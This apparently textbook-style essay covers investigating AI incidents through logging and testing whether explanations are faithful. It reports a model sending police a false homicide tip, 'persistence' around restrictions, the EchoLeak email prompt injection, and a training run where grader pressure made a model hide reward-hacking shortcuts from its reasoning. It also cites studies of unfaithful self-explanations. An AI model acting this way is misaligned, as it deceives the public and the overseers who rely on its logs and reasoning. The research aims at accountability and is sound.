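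Outsiders can rarely investigate an action this fully. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential information. Microsoft then fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could identify the email and the filter failure from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed the activity logs and the chain of thought to settle that, and the change log as well to judge the fix.

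### A false tip to the police

Records also help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search for those security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September 2026 that it had found nothing else as serious.

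A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a series of less severe actions, some of them on US government websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none, and submitted the form without a name or contact details.

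Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The model had sent it 72 days earlier. The company told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ), and said it had done so as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The review accounts for about the last ten days. The first 72 are harder to explain, but the tip was easy to miss. The police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so nobody outside Anthropic had cause to complain. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A search for broken instructions or signs of hacking could therefore have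 overlooked the transcript.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in the October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. But it describes the tip as example content that the model produced for its task without trying to mislead anyone. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the gap in the instructions and the access to live websites were contextual factors, and treating a real police form as an exercise was an error of understanding. Anthropic tentatively infers this error from the recorded instructions and submitted text, and says its view may change with further analysis.

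### How much to keep, for how long, and for whom

The law leaves makers to decide much of what to record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a maker should check which dates are in force.

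A team building a robot should use its risk assessment to decide what to log. For each accident in the assessment, the team can ask what an investigator would need in order to tell the possible causes apart, and add any missing channel. It should then set the sampling rate high enough to capture the shortest event that matters. For agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend complete logs of every component by default, which is sensible because the relevant text could be anywhere. But these logs will contain private conversations, documents and sometimes passwords.

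Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored. If a 30-day limit had applied to the test logs, the record of the police tip would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked for it. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, or from the start when an agent does riskier work such as making purchases. A developer could also keep a brief record of every outward action, such as a payment or a submitted form, for much longer than the conversations around it. Investigators of an old incident could then find out what the agent did, though they might not be able to find out why.

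It is reasonable to give the public redacted reports and investigators fuller access to the records, provided that the investigators do not all work for the developer. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and for severe incidents they propose secure access to the model itself, on the developer's premises if necessary. In Tempe, Uber supplied the playback of its own car's data, but NTSB could compare the car's movements with separate records from Volvo's equipment, and the two agreed. Outside access can also improve a company's own search. Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed only when it was assembling records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

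## Getting an explanation from a neural network and testing it

Even a good log would record only that the care robot's detector scored the camera image 97 per cent "clear". To explain the score, an engineer can calculate how much each part of the input contributed, or trace the computation inside the network. If the system includes a language model, the engineer can also ask it for an explanation. Any of these methods can give a wrong explanation, so the engineer has to test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually determined the output.

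### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. One common version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

Suppose a network scores loan applications from 0 to 1, using only income and debt, and gives an applicant 0.45. The engineer works out that the score would be 0.50 with neither input known, 0.70 with income alone and 0.40 with debt alone. An input's effect on the score depends on which input the network gets first, so the method averages that effect over both orders.

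| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values add up to −0.05, the change from 0.50 to 0.45. But the averages hide an interaction between income and debt, since the debt figure lowers this applicant's score by 0.25 once the network has the income figure. Anyone who read only the final row might expect a score of 0.625 without the debt figure, when it would be 0.70.

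The calculation also depends on what "not known" means. A network needs a number for every input, so the engineer usually replaces the unknown inputs with values from other applicants and averages the results. A different set of applicants gives different Shapley values. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software normally estimates the Shapley values from a sample of those combinations.

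Lenders have a practical reason to accept these complications. US law requires them to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to select those reasons with a Shapley-type method. Such a method suits loan decisions because the inputs have names. The care robot's inputs are pixels, so attribution would highlight a patch of them, perhaps the floor between the legs of the walking frame, without showing what the network had computed from them.

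Attribution is also evidence only about the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not establish how the world works. Finding that debt lowered the score does not show that debt makes people default.

### Asking the model

When a language model answers the "why" and "what if" questions of user levels 3 and 4 in IEEE 7001, it generates more text with the same network. This process does not guarantee that the explanation is connected to the computation behind the original action.

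The chain of thought is more plausible as evidence, because the model writes it first and then uses it as input for what follows. On a hard problem, the model may not be able to reach the answer without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives the conditions for relying on this text for oversight. The model must need it for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must match the model's computation. Monitoring it must also catch harmful behaviour, and catch more than monitoring the model's actions alone.

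Some recent models are harder to monitor than their predecessors. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and that it could do far more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each of their five conditions and found that none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported all five indicators.

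Training can also make the text misleading. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the grading process could see a model's written reasoning, which put pressure on what the model wrote there. Words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. Google also looked for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

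Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but the same thing could happen in a larger one. An investigator should therefore ask what the developer rewarded and penalised in training before relying on a chain of thought.

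### Tracing the computation

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose units correspond more closely to recognisable concepts, and followed which units activated which others. One path estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two combined to give 95.

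When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right and that method works, but the explanation did not match the computation they had traced, a mismatch nobody could have discovered from the model's words.

The main strength of tracing is that researchers can check it by experiment. If they think a unit matters, they can suppress it and see whether the output changes as expected. The main weakness is incomplete coverage. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding its results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. The substitute can also behave differently from the original network.

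By September 2026, researchers were checking models' written reasoning by intervening inside the models, as in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), but that paper still describes people as having a limited view of the internals. For now, an investigator has a better chance of testing a specific suspicion than of getting a full account of why the detector reported a clear path. One such suspicion might be that it responded to the floor and ignored the frame's legs.

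### Testing an explanation by prediction

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset, with at most two details changed, such as the patient's age.
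3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the first model will answer the new question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both guesses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

**Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

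Suppose the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of its mistakes. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made prediction worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results of five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

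That is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that models can report on their own workings. When the researchers swapped in explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Another capable model could therefore supply most of the benefit without access to the first model's internals. Self-explanations had an advantage in all five families, but it was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

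Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

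Only the second question exposed the problem, because the first explanation was coherent and many people would accept the principle. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is an average, so a good score doesn't prove that a particular explanation is true. But an investigator can use the same technique on a single accident. If the care robot's maker blames dim light, the investigator can brighten the logged image and run the detector again. If the detector still reports a clear path, dim light is at most part of the cause.

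### Testing an explanation with planted hints

Another approach is to plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint in those cases, since it caused the change.

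Over 41,832 runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9 per cent of the time. Model family and training method predicted these rates better than model size did.

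A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A user who sees only the answer will therefore usually miss the hint's influence, even when the retained logs show it. Keyword searches are crude, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### Why the tests disagree

A gain of 30 per cent and an acknowledgement rate of 80 per cent measure different things. An explanation can help people predict answers to ordinary questions even if it omits a planted hint, and it can mention the hint without helping with anything else.

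The tests also have different limitations. Planted hints work only on models that are swayed by them, and Mayne and colleagues argue that newer models are swayed less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Their own test avoids this problem, but the models in it had no clear incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to obscure its reasoning.

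The same test can give different results depending on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

People can also disagree about what makes an explanation "faithful". A lender's network might refuse anyone with a large debt or a missed payment. If an applicant has both, an explanation that mentions only the debt passes a test of sufficiency, because the debt alone would have led to refusal. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the network would still refuse the applicant if the debt were removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria, and a third that checks how well attributions predict changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of test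 by what the explanation is for. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to be told both reasons.

Some measures of faithfulness may be bad. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was known to report influences on its answers more often than the other. One measure was based on the assumption that removing the chain of thought would change the more faithful model's answers more. Removing it changed them less, so the measure ranked the two models in the wrong order.

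Researchers struggle to catch such errors because they rarely know the true reasoning. For this reason, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built tasks in which different intermediate steps lead to different outputs, so the output shows which steps produced it. This gave them 3,066 chains of thought with known labels, from 10 models and 13 tasks, against which to check the measures. They concluded that the metrics they tested do not measure faithfulness. Until a measure has passed a check of this kind, a maker should not offer its score alone as proof that a product's explanations are true.

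### How long a complete explanation has to be

Better tests would not remove every obstacle. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system cannot perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

**prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task**

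The prediction error is −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system assigns to the correct output *y* for the input *x*. It is small when the system performs well. The complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces *y* from *x*. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Length is a proxy for readability, because people cannot take in an explanation that is too long.

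Suppose the shortest program for the correct reply to a question is 10,000 bits long, and the system's prediction error is 3,000 bits. The explanation must then be at least about 7,000 bits long. If the system improves and its error falls to 1,000 bits, the minimum rises to about 9,000.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This is sound advice for explaining a model's whole behaviour, but the IEEE principle concerns one decision. The theorem also covers single inputs, though it requires little of explanations for them. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so the output's complexity is never much greater than its length. The 7,000 bits in the example are 1,000 characters of plain English text, or one long paragraph. The inequality rules out almost nothing for a yes-or-no decision such as "clear" or "obstacle".

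These are minimum lengths, and a real explanation might need to be far longer. The limit also becomes severe if the explanation has to reproduce all the network's internal numbers, which Suzuki and Wang's framework can treat as part of the output. But the theorem does not prove that the basis of a single decision cannot be discovered. An investigator who wants to know why the detector missed the walking frame needs only the factors that made the difference, not the probability of every possible output.

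### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. A readable model, such as a short list of rules, is its own explanation. In one of Rudin's examples, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

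The readable model has to make the decisions itself. If a bank uses a network to decide and a simple model to explain its decisions, the two can give different results for an applicant, and the explanation will then be false.

How much accuracy is lost this way depends on the task. Rudin held that little or no accuracy is often lost for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt, though finding a good readable model may take more skill and computing time. Suzuki and Wang accept that a simpler model may allow a completely faithful explanation but perform less well. The loss is likely to be large for camera images and open-ended conversation, since nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a walking frame in any light or holds a conversation as well as a language model.

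A readable rule can also be a bad one. The care robot's sonar rule, for example, misses the thin legs of the frame. The maker could instead keep the network for planning routes and add a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact. The switch would limit the harm from bumps, though it would not prevent them all. Investigators could then fully explain why the robot stopped, or failed to stop, after it touched the frame. They would still need the methods above to find out why it drove towards the frame.
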